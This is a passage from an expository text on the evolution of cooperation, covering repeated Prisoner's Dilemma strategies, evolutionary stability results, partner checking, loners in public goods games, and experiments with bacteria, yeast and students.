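The two strategies that recover best from mistakes are the worst at invading defectors, because they lose more each time they meet one. But in games of 100 rounds, their advantage among themselves is about 194, compared with 133 for Tit for Tat. This explains why, in the simulations that Doebeli and Hauert review, both strategies became common only after Tit for Tat had reduced the number of defectors.

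Imhof and colleagues measured how much Tit for Tat helps win-stay, lose-shift against defectors under weak selection. When the only other strategies were Always Cooperate and Always Defect, win-stay, lose-shift prevailed if b/c was greater than 3. At that ratio, its barrier against defectors is one half in a very long game, so it and Always Defect are equally good at replacing each other. Adding Tit for Tat lowered the required ratio to 2, because Tit for Tat can displace the defectors and win-stay, lose-shift then only has to resist them. It resists them if b − c, its payoff per round among its own kind, is greater than the b/2 that a defector gets from it.

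Tit for Tat almost disappeared. In a numerical example with 10,000 individuals and c = 1, defectors had a long-run share of 92 per cent at b = 2, while win-stay, lose-shift had 96.5 per cent at b = 2.5. When Imhof and colleagues added a generous strategy that overlooked one defection in ten, it had 67 per cent at b = 2 and defectors had 30 per cent.

### When these conditions change

Win-stay, lose-shift works this well only if partners move at the same time. Many animals take turns instead, as when one grooms the other and then waits. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* considers strategies that depend only on each player's last move. If players take turns and make mistakes, none of the cooperative strategies is evolutionarily stable, and those that come closest must cooperate with a certain probability after mutual defection. Cooperation still evolves in simulations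 of the alternating game. It is often less common than in the simultaneous game, but the difference is smaller than the stability results would suggest.

Longer memory seems to help reciprocators. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* compares strategies that sustain cooperation with strategies that sustain defection, among players that respond to several of their partner's past moves. If cooperators give up little enough relative to the benefit they provide, cooperative strategies take up more of the range of possible strategies than defecting ones do, and their relative share grows as players remember more moves. Random mutations are then more likely to produce a strategy close to a stable cooperative one, but this does not by itself lower the barrier each cooperative mutant faces.

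*Coordinated reciprocity*, a recent alternative, keeps a running tally of how consistent the two players' actions have been. Two players with the same threshold can correct errors and return to cooperation, according to *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025). *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes evolutionary dynamics that lead to almost full cooperation in settings that normally lead to defection. The thresholds of 2 and 3 for b/c therefore apply to particular sets of strategies and a particular evolutionary process, not to reciprocity in general.

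### Do animals play this game?

The evidence that animals reciprocate in this way is weak. Leimar and McNamara review experiments in which pairs of rats received the rewards of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The rats usually ended up cooperating little. In some experiments both rats cooperated in almost half the rounds, but the pattern of their moves matched neither Tit for Tat nor win-stay, lose-shift. Blue jays did not learn to cooperate under Prisoner's Dilemma rewards, though they did when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever the partner did.

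These animals were learning an artificial task, so the results are weak evidence of what selection has produced in nature. The best-known candidates for reciprocity in the wild are also uncertain. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and reciprocity may be part of the reason, but the bats also help relatives and choose among many partners. Leimar and McNamara doubt that pairs of animals often face anything like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If they are right, the low barrier facing Tit for Tat explains how reciprocity could begin, but not most animal cooperation.

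## Is Always Defect an ESS when every repeated strategy is allowed?

Always Defect is not an evolutionarily stable strategy if players can use any rule for the repeated game and never make mistakes. Some rules always defect against defectors but would cooperate with a partner that cooperated first. In a population of defectors, these rules earn the same payoff as Always Defect, so they can spread by chance, and cooperators can then invade. Always Defect becomes an ESS again if players sometimes make mistakes, or if selection favors the simpler of two rules with equal payoffs.

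### How a neutral mutant lets cooperation in

Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so it defects in every round against both Always Defect and itself. The two strategies therefore earn the same payoff in every pairing, and Always Defect fails the second ESS condition, which applies to ties.

Everyone still defects during this drift, but it can affect how well a second mutant does. García and van Veelen give the example of Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner's previous move. The table shows total payoffs with b = 3, c = 1 and a 0.9 chance of another round (w).

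| | Against Always Defect | Against Suspicious Tit for Tat | Against Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| **Suspicious Tit for Tat** | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| **Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat** | −1.9 | 17 | 20 |

A lone Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat player among defectors cooperates twice without return and gets −1.9. Against a suspicious player it loses 1 in the first round, but both cooperate from the second round on because the suspicious player copies its first move. It does better than the defectors once suspicious players make up about 10 per cent of the population. Always Defect then dies out, and the other two strategies settle at about 17 Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat players for every suspicious one. García and van Veelen call this two-step route an indirect invasion.

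Ordinary Tit for Tat could also be the second mutant, and it needs the same 10 per cent. Either mutant gains from suspicious players only if w > c/b, which is also the condition for Tit for Tat to resist defectors.

The first step depends on luck. A neutral mutant has a 1 in k chance of reaching k copies, so a single suspicious player's descendants have a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 10 per cent of a population of 100, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance in a population of 10,000. Still, selection does not oppose this drift, whereas it does oppose a lone Tit for Tat player.

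### Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem

Every other deterministic strategy has the same weakness. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved this for games in which the future matters enough. (A pure strategy is one that never chooses at random.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* lists their definition of stability beside Maynard Smith's. Under their definition, a common strategy is still stable if a mutant ties with it, as long as the mutant does no better than the common strategy against any third strategy. The theorem does not rely on such harmless ties, because it is always possible to design a third strategy against which the mutant does better.

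Call the common strategy I. The idea of the proof is to construct two mutants, J and K:

1. K opens with the opposite of I's first move. In the second round, I responds by either cooperating or defecting.
2. From the third round, K always defects against a partner that responded as I does, and always cooperates with a partner that responded the other way.
3. J behaves exactly like I, except that it gives the other response to K's opening and then exploits K's cooperation.

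K's opening move never occurs when I and J play each other, so they tie. Against K, J may lose c in the second round, but it gains more than that later if the game is likely enough to continue. J therefore does better than I whenever a few K players are present.

For Always Defect, Suspicious Tit for Tat can serve as J and Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat as K. The theorem also applies to cooperative strategies. In a population of Tit for Tat players, Suspicious Tit for Tat can serve as K. The two strategies take turns defecting on each other, and Tit for Tat gets 8.9. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, overlooks the first defection and gets 17 against the same opponent. It therefore gains on Tit for Tat as long as mutation keeps supplying suspicious players. Once Tit for Two Tats is common, a cheat that defects every other round gets 25.3 against it, more than the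 20 that Tit for Two Tats players get from each other.

The theorem is therefore no evidence that defection is less stable than cooperation. Boyd and Lorberbaum directed it at Axelrod, who had argued for reciprocity partly by claiming that reciprocal strategies were evolutionarily stable. Later proofs extended the result to strategies that choose at random.

### How large a majority does each strategy need?

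Axelrod had used a weaker test, which he called collective stability. A strategy passes if no mutant does better against it than it does against itself. Always Defect always passes, and Tit for Tat passes if games are long enough, so this test cannot distinguish between them either.

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) compared how stable strategies are by asking how common each must be before selection can no longer reduce its share, whatever strategies invade. Cooperative strategies that retaliate need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies need larger shares, and pure defection is the least robust.

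Suppose, for example, that newcomers recognise each other by an unusual series of opening moves, then cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. In a very long game, the opening hardly affects the average payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, Tit for Tat players and newcomers each get about 2 per round from their own group and about 0 from the other, so whichever group is larger does better. Defectors get about 0 from everyone. Even a small group of newcomers does better than the defectors, and the longer the game, the smaller the group can be.

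Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem is compatible with Axelrod's intuition that reciprocators have an advantage. Neither Always Defect nor reciprocating strategies are ESSs, but reciprocators can withstand a much larger invasion. Being in the majority protects reciprocators only from selection, so players that always cooperate can still replace them by drift.

### What mistakes do to the ties

The neutral mutants above depend on exact ties, which mistakes break. Suppose again that players make mistakes in 1 per cent of rounds, so defectors occasionally cooperate by accident. Another defector ignores this, but a suspicious player cooperates in the next round and gets nothing for it. The suspicious player ends up about 0.09 behind over an average of ten rounds, so Always Defect now meets the first ESS condition against it.

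Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, generalized the argument. If mistakes are always possible, every sequence of moves sometimes occurs. A pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence. Always Defect meets this requirement, but ordinary Tit for Tat does not, because a player whose own mistake provoked a retaliation would do better to accept it than to retaliate in turn. Boyd showed that a modified version of Tit for Tat also meets the requirement.

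Mistakes therefore make both defection and a form of reciprocity stable. *Instability of Equilibria with Private Monitoring* (Heller, 2015) considers players who sometimes misperceive each other's moves. It gives a barrier for Always Defect, which is a share of the population below which no mutant can invade. With b = 3 and c = 1, the barrier is 5 per cent when games last ten rounds on average and 0.5 per cent when they last 100.

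Misperception undermines cooperation more in Heller's model, because neither player knows what the other has perceived. Most known ways to sustain cooperation in such games keep players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, at least at some points in the game. A few players who always defect then do no worse against the cooperators, and they do better against each other than the cooperators do against them, so defection takes over. The exceptions require players to communicate or to misperceive in similar ways.

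Lorberbaum, Bohning and colleagues (2002), in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, argue that the absence of an ESS may be a "mathematical technicality" about players who are too perfect. They required every strategy to keep at least a small chance of cooperating and a small chance of defecting after any history. Among strategies that remember only the last round, they found exactly three ESSs:

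- Always Defect;
- win-stay, lose-shift;
- Grudge, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round.

Clemens (2013), in *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a student draft, adds that only Always Defect is stable for all payoffs. In the simple game, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if b is above 2c, and Grudge only if b is below 3c. Grudge players hardly cooperate in long games. If each makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, their cooperation breaks down after about 50 rounds and takes about 10,000 rounds to restore, because both must cooperate by mistake in the same round. A reviewer of the draft doubts Lorberbaum's proof but does not identify an error.

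Very rare mistakes can make Always Defect an ESS without making it last much longer. With the 1 per cent error rate and ten-round games, Suspicious Tit for Tat and ordinary Tit for Tat can each spread among defectors only above 6.7 per cent of the population. But a lone Tit for Tat player scores about 1.07 less than the defectors, while a lone suspicious player scores only 0.09 less, a disadvantage that luck can easily outweigh in a small population. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general result, that vanishingly small error rates have a vanishingly small effect on which strategies evolve.

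### What if simpler strategies have an advantage?

Always Defect is simpler than Suspicious Tit for Tat because it doesn't require keeping track of a partner's behaviour. If simplicity decides between strategies that have equal payoffs, Always Defect is favoured over Suspicious Tit for Tat.

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) treats each strategy as a machine and measures its complexity by its number of internal states. Always Defect needs one state, while Tit for Tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Players care first about their average payoff in an endless game, and prefer the machine with fewer states if payoffs are equal. Volij proves that Always Defect is then the only ESS.

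Always Defect resists every mutant because the only other one-state machine is Always Cooperate, which does worse against defectors. Tit for Tat does not, because its players never need to retaliate against each other. Always Cooperate can therefore do as well among them with one fewer state, so it spreads, and defectors can then exploit it.

The general proof is similar. For any machine with at least two states, there is another of the same size that makes the same moves against the original and would make them against any partner. The two tie, so the original is not an ESS. Always Defect can then invade this second machine because it is simpler and gets at least as high a payoff.

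The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson had used the same kind of machine in 1992 and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that stable machines cooperate in nearly every round. Volij traces the disagreement to the order in which payoffs and simplicity are compared. If a few Tit for Tat players enter a population of defectors, their loss in the first round does not affect their average payoff in an endless game. They therefore do as well against a defector as another defector does, and they get 2 per round when they meet each other. Binmore and Samuelson count payoffs from all meetings before they consider simplicity, so Tit for Tat invades. Volij's definition uses simplicity to break the tie against the common strategy before counting the rare meetings between mutants, so the simpler Always Defect keeps Tit for Tat out.

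Which order is more realistic depends on whether the saving from a simpler rule outweighs the payoff from those rare meetings. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) studies small but positive complexity costs in games that may end after any round. With these costs, Always Defect has an invasion barrier that holds against every mutant, while every cooperative equilibrium remains open to indirect invasion. Even so, the average level of cooperation can be anywhere between zero and its level without the costs, depending on how small the costs are and how large the population is.

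In *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, Norman (2018) applies a different notion of stability to extremely patient players. Permanent defection is not stable in this sense, but a set of strategies similar to Tit for Tat contains a stable set.

### Why populations keep changing

García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that indirect invasions can upset every equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant drifts into the population and gives a second mutant a selective advantage. No strategy is then stable forever, so the relevant measure is how long a population spends cooperating and how long it spends defecting.

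Such mutants might be too rare to matter, so García and van Veelen also ran simulations. Each strategy was a machine like Volij's, with no limit on its number of states and no penalty for complexity. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move a player made in it, or change the transitions between states. The populations started with everyone defecting. In their 2018 account, games lasted four rounds on average, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

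The populations went back and forth between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent nearly all their time at or near an equilibrium, as the theory predicts, but they kept leaving one equilibrium for another. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80 per cent of these departures in populations of more than 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. Allowing more complex strategies would not end the cycles, because the theorem covers strategies of any complexity.

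Drift can open both defecting and cooperative populations to invasion, but not always equally easily. In the earlier example with b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds on average, a cooperative mutant can invade a defecting population once Suspicious Tit for Tat has drifted to about 10 per cent of it. Defectors can invade a Tit for Tat population only after players that always cooperate have drifted to about 63 per cent. A neutral mutant is about six times as likely to reach 10 per cent as 63 per cent. These are only two of many possible routes, however, and the mutation process determines which ones a population follows.

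The 2010 discussion-paper version of *In and out of equilibrium* argues that, because of the way indirect invasions work, populations should on average be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative. Graser and colleagues' more recent simulations show that cooperation is still fragile at any particular time. It usually broke down completely before it returned, so the population went back to full defection very regularly.

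### What changes the average

García and van Veelen argue that how mutation explores possible strategies affects cooperation more than how intelligent the strategies are. Much of the theory assumes that mutations are very rare. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) drops this assumption and finds that mutation can promote cooperation in the infinitely repeated game.

The modeller's choice of strategies also affects how much cooperation evolves. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compare the familiar set of Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat with larger sets. The three-strategy model leaves out Suspicious Tit for Tat, although it is no more complex than Tit for Tat. A strategy that uses only the partner's last move is defined by its opening move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection, so there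 are eight such strategies. Including all eight lowered average cooperation modestly but noticeably. The smaller set produces more cooperation partly because two of its three strategies are cooperative, which inflates cooperation when selection is weak.

Graser and colleagues find that letting players leave their partners gives a population another way to evolve out of defection. A player that defects once and then leaves is a neutral mutant among defectors. If such players take over, a second mutant can invade by defecting in the first round, staying, and then cooperating with any partner that also stays. It loses nothing against players that leave and gains when it meets another of its kind. Unlike the route through Suspicious Tit for Tat, this one works however low the chance of another round is.

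Leaving also lets cheats escape punishment, so a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round cannot be an equilibrium. Even so, average cooperation was 42 per cent higher when players could leave, across benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and a wide range of game lengths, although the exact figure depends on the range chosen.

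## Can checking partners or refusing to play hold defectors in check?

Checking partners and refusing to play can both hold defectors in check, even if partners never meet again. Cooperators who can give up some of their gains to check a partner's character have more reason to do so when defectors are common, and this can keep defectors in the minority. Individuals who refuse to play also do better than defectors when defectors are common, and their refusal can then give cooperators a chance to recover. But a lone cooperator among defectors may still be unable to invade.

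### Paying to find an honest partner

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt can benefit the people who feel them. A blush may expose a lie, but a reputation for blushing is a great advantage when others have to decide whom to trust (Frank 1987, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*). Honest people can then look for each other, though they may not always bother, because judging a stranger's character takes time and effort.

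Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector that meets a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. A cooperator can give up 1 to check possible partners and be sure of ending up with another cooperator, which leaves it with 3. A cooperator that accepts anybody gets 4x on average, where x is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore better when 4x is below 3, which means cooperators make up less than 75 per cent of the population.

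| Share of cooperators | Do cooperators check? | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | No | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 95% | No | 3.8 | 5.8 |

When cooperators make up less than 75 per cent of the population, they check partners and pair off with each other. Defectors are left with only other defectors as partners, so cooperators increase. Above 75 per cent, nobody checks and defectors increase. The population therefore stays close to 75 per cent cooperators. At that point cooperators get a payoff of 3 whether they check or not, while defectors get 2 if cooperators are checking and 5 if they are not. Defectors also average 3 if cooperators check two thirds of the time.

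Defectors lose their advantage here because cooperators become more careful, not because defectors run out of cooperators to exploit. As in the snowdrift game, the equilibrium is poor for the population, since everyone averages a payoff of 3 and a population of trusting cooperators would average 4.

The more checking reduces a cooperator's payoff, the more common defectors are. If checking reduces the payoff by 0.4, cooperators settle at 90 per cent of the population, and if it reduces the payoff by 1.5, they settle at 62.5 per cent. If the reduction is more than 2, a cooperator that checks gets less than a defector gets from another defector, so defectors take over. At the other extreme, Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Defectors could then deal only with each other, and they would die out.

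### When honest partners are hard to find

The example assumes that checking takes the same effort however rare cooperators are. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, writes that if almost everyone cheats, the few honest people will spend great effort to find each other. That effort may be more than the partnership is worth.

Suppose instead that a cooperator loses k for each candidate it checks. It checks 1/x candidates on average to find a cooperator, so it gets 4 − k/x. If k is 1, this is never more than the 4x it would get by accepting anybody, and defectors take over. If k is 0.1, a cooperator does better by checking when x is between about 3 and 97 per cent. But cooperators who check get more than the defectors' 2 only if x is above 5 per cent.

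With this more realistic cost, cooperators die out if they start below 5 per cent and settle at about 97 per cent if they start above it, so defection is an ESS again. Checking can keep defectors rare in a population that already has enough cooperators, but it does not help the first few cooperators find each other.

### Can defectors learn to look honest?

Checking works only if defectors cannot pass as cooperators. A defector that blushed and smiled like an honest person would get a payoff of 6 from a cooperator that had just given up part of its own payoff to check it. Such defectors would spread, and checking would become worthless.

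According to Collins, Frank argues that emotions are hard to fake. If faking were easy, people would stop relying on emotions as signals, and there would be nothing to gain by faking them. Collins is not fully convinced, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race in which people evolve to become better at both reading and manipulating others. The two abilities might stay level, or one could get ahead.

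People seem to have some ability to judge strangers. In an experiment that Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) call a classic, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let participants talk briefly before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The participants then predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance, even though they knew during the conversation that the game was coming and so had a reason to deceive.

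Beating chance is not enough to protect cooperators, however. With the payoffs above, a cooperator's chance of having a cooperative partner must exceed a defector's by more than 50 percentage points, even if checking doesn't reduce the payoff. If checking reduces it by 1, the difference must exceed 75 points. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports that people could predict choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance, but that selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators. If income in such games is a fair guide to fitness, selection would favour the selfish players.

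### Refusing to play

A simpler defence is to refuse to play, which doesn't require recognising anyone. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) adds a third type, the loner, to a public goods game. Loners never take part and live on a small income that doesn't depend on others.

Suppose five individuals, drawn at random from a large population, can play the linear public goods game described earlier. Loners refuse and get 1 each. The others play, with contributions of 1 that triple in value, and share the pool equally among themselves. If only one individual is willing to play, there is no game, and that individual also gets 1.

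Without loners, defectors would take over and everyone would end up with a payoff of 0. The next table gives the average payoffs when one type makes up 90 per cent of the population and the other two 5 per cent each.

| Most common type | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Loners' payoff | Who does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 1.88 | 2.24 | 1 | Defectors |
| Defectors | −0.24 | 0.12 | 1 | Loners |
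| Loners | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1 | Cooperators |

The spread of each type allows another to spread, as in Rock-Scissors-Paper. Defectors exploit a population of cooperators, and once they have nobody left to exploit, loners do better than defectors.

Cooperators do best among loners because the games are small. When 90 per cent of the population refuses to play, most games that take place have just two participants. Each contribution of 1 becomes 3, and the contributor gets back half of that, 1.5, which is more than it put in. A cooperator in a pair nets 2 if its partner cooperates and 0.5 if its partner defects, while a defector nets 1.5 or 0 in the same two cases. With three participants, a contributor gets back exactly 1, and with five it gets back 0.6. As cooperators multiply, the games become larger, and defecting again brings the higher payoff.

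All three types average a payoff of 1 when the population has about 46 per cent loners, 27 per cent cooperators and 27 per cent defectors. Under the replicator equation, the population circles around this point without getting closer to it. Hauert and colleagues found that the cycles shrink and the population settles at the equilibrium if individuals sometimes switch to whatever strategy is currently best, but that the cycles continue if individuals copy any randomly chosen individual that is doing better.

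Defection is not an ESS in this game because a loner, who gets 1, can invade a population of defectors, who get about 0. A single cooperator cannot invade them directly, since it would get −0.4. It can enter a population of loners at no disadvantage, because it has nobody to play with and also gets 1. When two cooperators happen to meet, they get 2 each. This two-step route from defection to cooperation resembles the indirect invasions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, except that selection, rather than chance, drives the first step.

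Cooperators persist, but over a full cycle every type averages the loner's income of 1, so individuals do no better than if the public good had never existed. The "Red Queen" in the title refers to this result, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. An average of 1 is still better than the 0 they would get if everyone had to play.

If the multiplier is 2 or less, loners dominate for long periods, with only short bursts of cooperation. Hauert and colleagues also placed the players on a grid, where each could play with its eight neighbours. Cooperators persisted there whenever the multiplier was above 2, but needed a multiplier of about 3.9 if everyone had to play. When the multiplier was only slightly above 2, however, the average payoff fell below 1, so the option of playing made the population worse off.

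EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* reports that a 2003 experiment by Semmann and colleagues confirmed the predicted oscillations. The players were people, who could choose to opt out. Bacteria cannot choose in this sense, but a strain that does not use the common resource can have the same effect.

### A loner strain of bacteria

In *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity*, Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that gathers iron using molecules called siderophores. The cooperator was a standard laboratory strain that releases pyoverdine, the main siderophore. The defector was a mutant of that strain that makes neither pyoverdine nor the bacterium's second siderophore.

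For the loner, the researchers looked for a natural strain with a different kind of pyoverdine, which the other two could not use. When iron was scarce, one of the six strains they tried lost to the cooperator but beat the defector. Its pyoverdine was about 74 per cent as good as the cooperator's at delivering iron. When they added plenty of iron, the loner beat both other strains. Its defeat by the cooperator therefore depended on competition for iron, but its success against the defector may partly reflect faster growth in general.

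Loners help these cooperators by reducing the number of cells that share the pyoverdine, whereas loners in the public goods game make the group smaller. Suppose ten cells share a small space and a cooperator gives up 0.2 to make pyoverdine worth 1. If all ten can use it, the cooperator gets back only 0.1. If seven of the ten are loners, three cells share it and the cooperator gets back 0.33, which is more than it gave up.

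Inglis and colleagues first grew the strains in pairs, in well-shaken cultures with little iron, and moved a tenth of each culture to fresh medium every day. Cooperators displaced loners, loners displaced defectors, and defectors outcompeted cooperators. New defectors also evolved from the cooperators. After ten days, or about 50 generations, the original and new defectors together had displaced the cooperators in 11 of 12 cultures.

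The researchers then started 12 cultures with all three strains. After ten days, every culture still contained all three, and their shares had shifted in the order the model predicted. The original cooperators were about six times as common as in the cultures without loners. New defectors evolved here too, but they were less common.

During the experiments, some loners evolved into cheats that made much less pyoverdine and could exploit the pyoverdine of other loners. These mutants beat the original loners but lost badly to cooperators. In six further cultures that began with all four types, the mutants quickly became rare, and within five days they had disappeared from three of the cultures. The other three types continued to cycle.

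This is good evidence that a loner can keep cooperators from disappearing, at least for a while. The researchers kept the experiments short to prevent adaptation to the laboratory from distorting the results, so the cultures could still have lost a strain later. It is also unclear why loners helped cooperators in shaken cultures. In the model, cooperators benefit from loners only if they share most of their pyoverdine with nearby cells, and shaking should spread it around. Inglis and colleagues suggest that the cells were dense enough to take up pyoverdine before it went far, or that turbulence kept small groups of cells together.

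### Do psychopaths persist because they are rare?

Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of manipulative and antisocial behaviour with little guilt or concern for others. In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey, who called it sociopathy, proposed that it persists because it is advantageous when rare. When few people are psychopaths, others have little reason to be suspicious. If psychopaths became common, people would be more careful and manipulation would be less effective, much as in Frank's model.

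Mealey, in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, argued that people vary in their genetic predisposition to sociopathy along a bell-shaped curve, and that frequency-dependent selection maintains a small, fixed percentage of sociopaths. In Mealey's account, certain social conditions and childhood experiences also make the behaviour more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Construction of Sociobiological Explanations* uses this proposal to show how sociobiological explanations work. Mealey first redescribed sociopaths as deceptive cheaters, which made it possible to apply the Prisoner's Dilemma to them.

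The behavioural geneticist Wim Crusio summarises the proposal as a claim that sociopathy is an evolutionarily stable strategy. But by Maynard Smith's definition, only the mixture of a few sociopaths and many other people would be stable, as with lifelong Hawks and Doves.

Crusio also criticized the proposal, arguing in *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995) that its evolutionary reasoning was flawed and that Mealey had read too much into the genetic evidence. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), Crusio added that at least one other hypothesis explained Mealey's data equally well.

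It is not hard to think of alternatives:

- Any bell-shaped curve has a few people at its extremes. About 2 per cent of people are more than two standard deviations above the average on any such trait, without any selection to keep them there.
- Harmful mutations may keep arising about as fast as selection removes them.
- Children may develop psychopathic traits in response to harsh surroundings, where such traits might be useful.

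We cannot tell which of these explanations is right from a low and steady rate of psychopathy, because frequency dependence could produce almost any rate. In the example from Frank's model, defectors settle at 25 per cent of the population if checking a partner lowers the payoff by 1, and at 2 per cent if it lowers the payoff by 0.08. Nobody has independently measured how much a person loses by checking a stranger for psychopathy, so the model can be made to fit whatever percentage psychologists find.

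Showing that psychopathy is partly heritable would not favour Mealey's explanation either, because all of these explanations allow for some inherited differences between people. *Is it good to be bad*, a later review, attributes psychopathy to interactions between genes and the environment, including differences in how people react to stress and risks in early development.

Evidence about fertility could be more useful. If psychopaths and other people are in balance, both should leave about the same number of descendants on average, as founders and joiners among the digger wasps should have done. If harmful mutations explain psychopathy, psychopaths should leave fewer. But the review proposes that social, cultural and developmental conditions affect whether psychopathic traits raise or lower fitness, so results from one society may not apply to another. Equal fertility would not prove Mealey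 right without evidence that psychopaths do worse where they are more common. The review also reports gaps in the evidence on whether psychopathic traits are adaptive at all.

### How people play the snowdrift game

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) tested more directly whether people behave differently in a snowdrift game and a Prisoner's Dilemma. They divided 96 students at the University of Lausanne into 48 pairs, and half of the pairs played each game. Partners could not see each other, and they played 12 rounds without knowing which would be the last.

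| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 300 | −100 | 400 | 0 |
| **Snowdrift game** | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0 |

The four payoffs average 150 in both games, which made the scores easier to compare. The students played for toy money, and the four highest scorers in each game won between 10 and 40 Swiss francs.

Students cooperated 48 per cent of the time in the snowdrift game and 29 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both games, cooperation was highest in the first round and fairly steady after that. If partners met only once, theory would predict 50 per cent cooperation in the snowdrift game and none in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

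The snowdrift result is close to the prediction, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the prediction applies to strangers who meet once, while these students could respond to what their partners had done. Kümmerli and colleagues classified about a fifth of the students as playing something like Tit for Tat and a third as playing something like win-stay, lose-shift. In both games, both groups scored higher than the remaining students. The experiment also used only one set of payoffs for each game. A stronger test would be to vary the payoffs and see whether cooperation rose and fell as the formula predicts.

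Women averaged a total of 1,441 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 783 for men, and pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men. There was no such difference in the snowdrift game. Kümmerli and colleagues consider any evolutionary explanation for the difference between the sexes speculative.

The students also lost points by failing to coordinate. Full cooperation would have earned each of them 3,600 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2,400 in the snowdrift game, but they averaged about 1,040 and 1,740. In the snowdrift game, partners get a total of 400 in any round in which at least one of them cooperates, so the average score implies that someone cooperated in about 73 per cent of rounds. The figure would be almost the same if each student had cooperated at random 48 per cent of the time. Partners who took turns would have cooperated about as often and earned the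 full 2,400 each.

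## When does cheating destroy the population it lives in?

Cheating can destroy a population that needs a minimum number of cooperators to keep growing. Evolutionary stability does not prevent this, because it describes the proportions of different types in a population, not the number of individuals.

Suppose each individual leaves 0.9 offspring plus its payoff from a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. A population of cooperators nearly doubles every generation, at 1.9 offspring each, while a population of defectors shrinks by 10 per cent. In any mixture, defectors leave 0.5 more offspring than cooperators, so they take over. Defection is an ESS in this game, but 1,000 defectors shrink to about five within 50 generations. The replicator equation doesn't show this decline because it describes only how each type does relative to the average.

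A population with a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors can also be at risk. Selection restores the mixture's proportions after a small disturbance, but a sudden fall in numbers may leave too few cooperators to support the rest of the population.

### A large yeast population with few cooperators

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, studied this risk in baker's yeast. As in Gore's earlier work, only the cooperators made invertase, the sugar-releasing enzyme. After about a day of growth, they moved 1/667 of each culture to fresh medium, so a population had to multiply 667-fold every day to maintain its size. Cultures in the earlier experiments had started each day at a fixed density, but here a culture that grew poorly one day started the next at a lower density and could then grow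 even less.

Even without cheats, a population of cooperators died out if it started too small, because sparse cells could not release enough sugar to grow quickly. Larger populations soon reached a stable size.

Sanchez and Gore then followed 60 mixed cultures for five days, with various starting densities and shares of cooperators. Density and the share of cooperators each seemed to change erratically, but plotting one against the other showed many of the cultures moving in a spiral. Allen and Nowak (2013) explain why in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*. When cooperators are scarce, there is less sugar and the population shrinks. Cooperators do better in a sparse population because they keep a little of the sugar they release, so their share rises and the sugar supply recovers. Cheats then grow faster again because they do not make the enzyme.

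The spirals led to an equilibrium with only 8.6 per cent cooperators. The population there had 57,800 cells per microlitre, nearly as many as the 59,600 in a population made up entirely of cooperators. The two populations fared differently when the researchers made conditions harsher.

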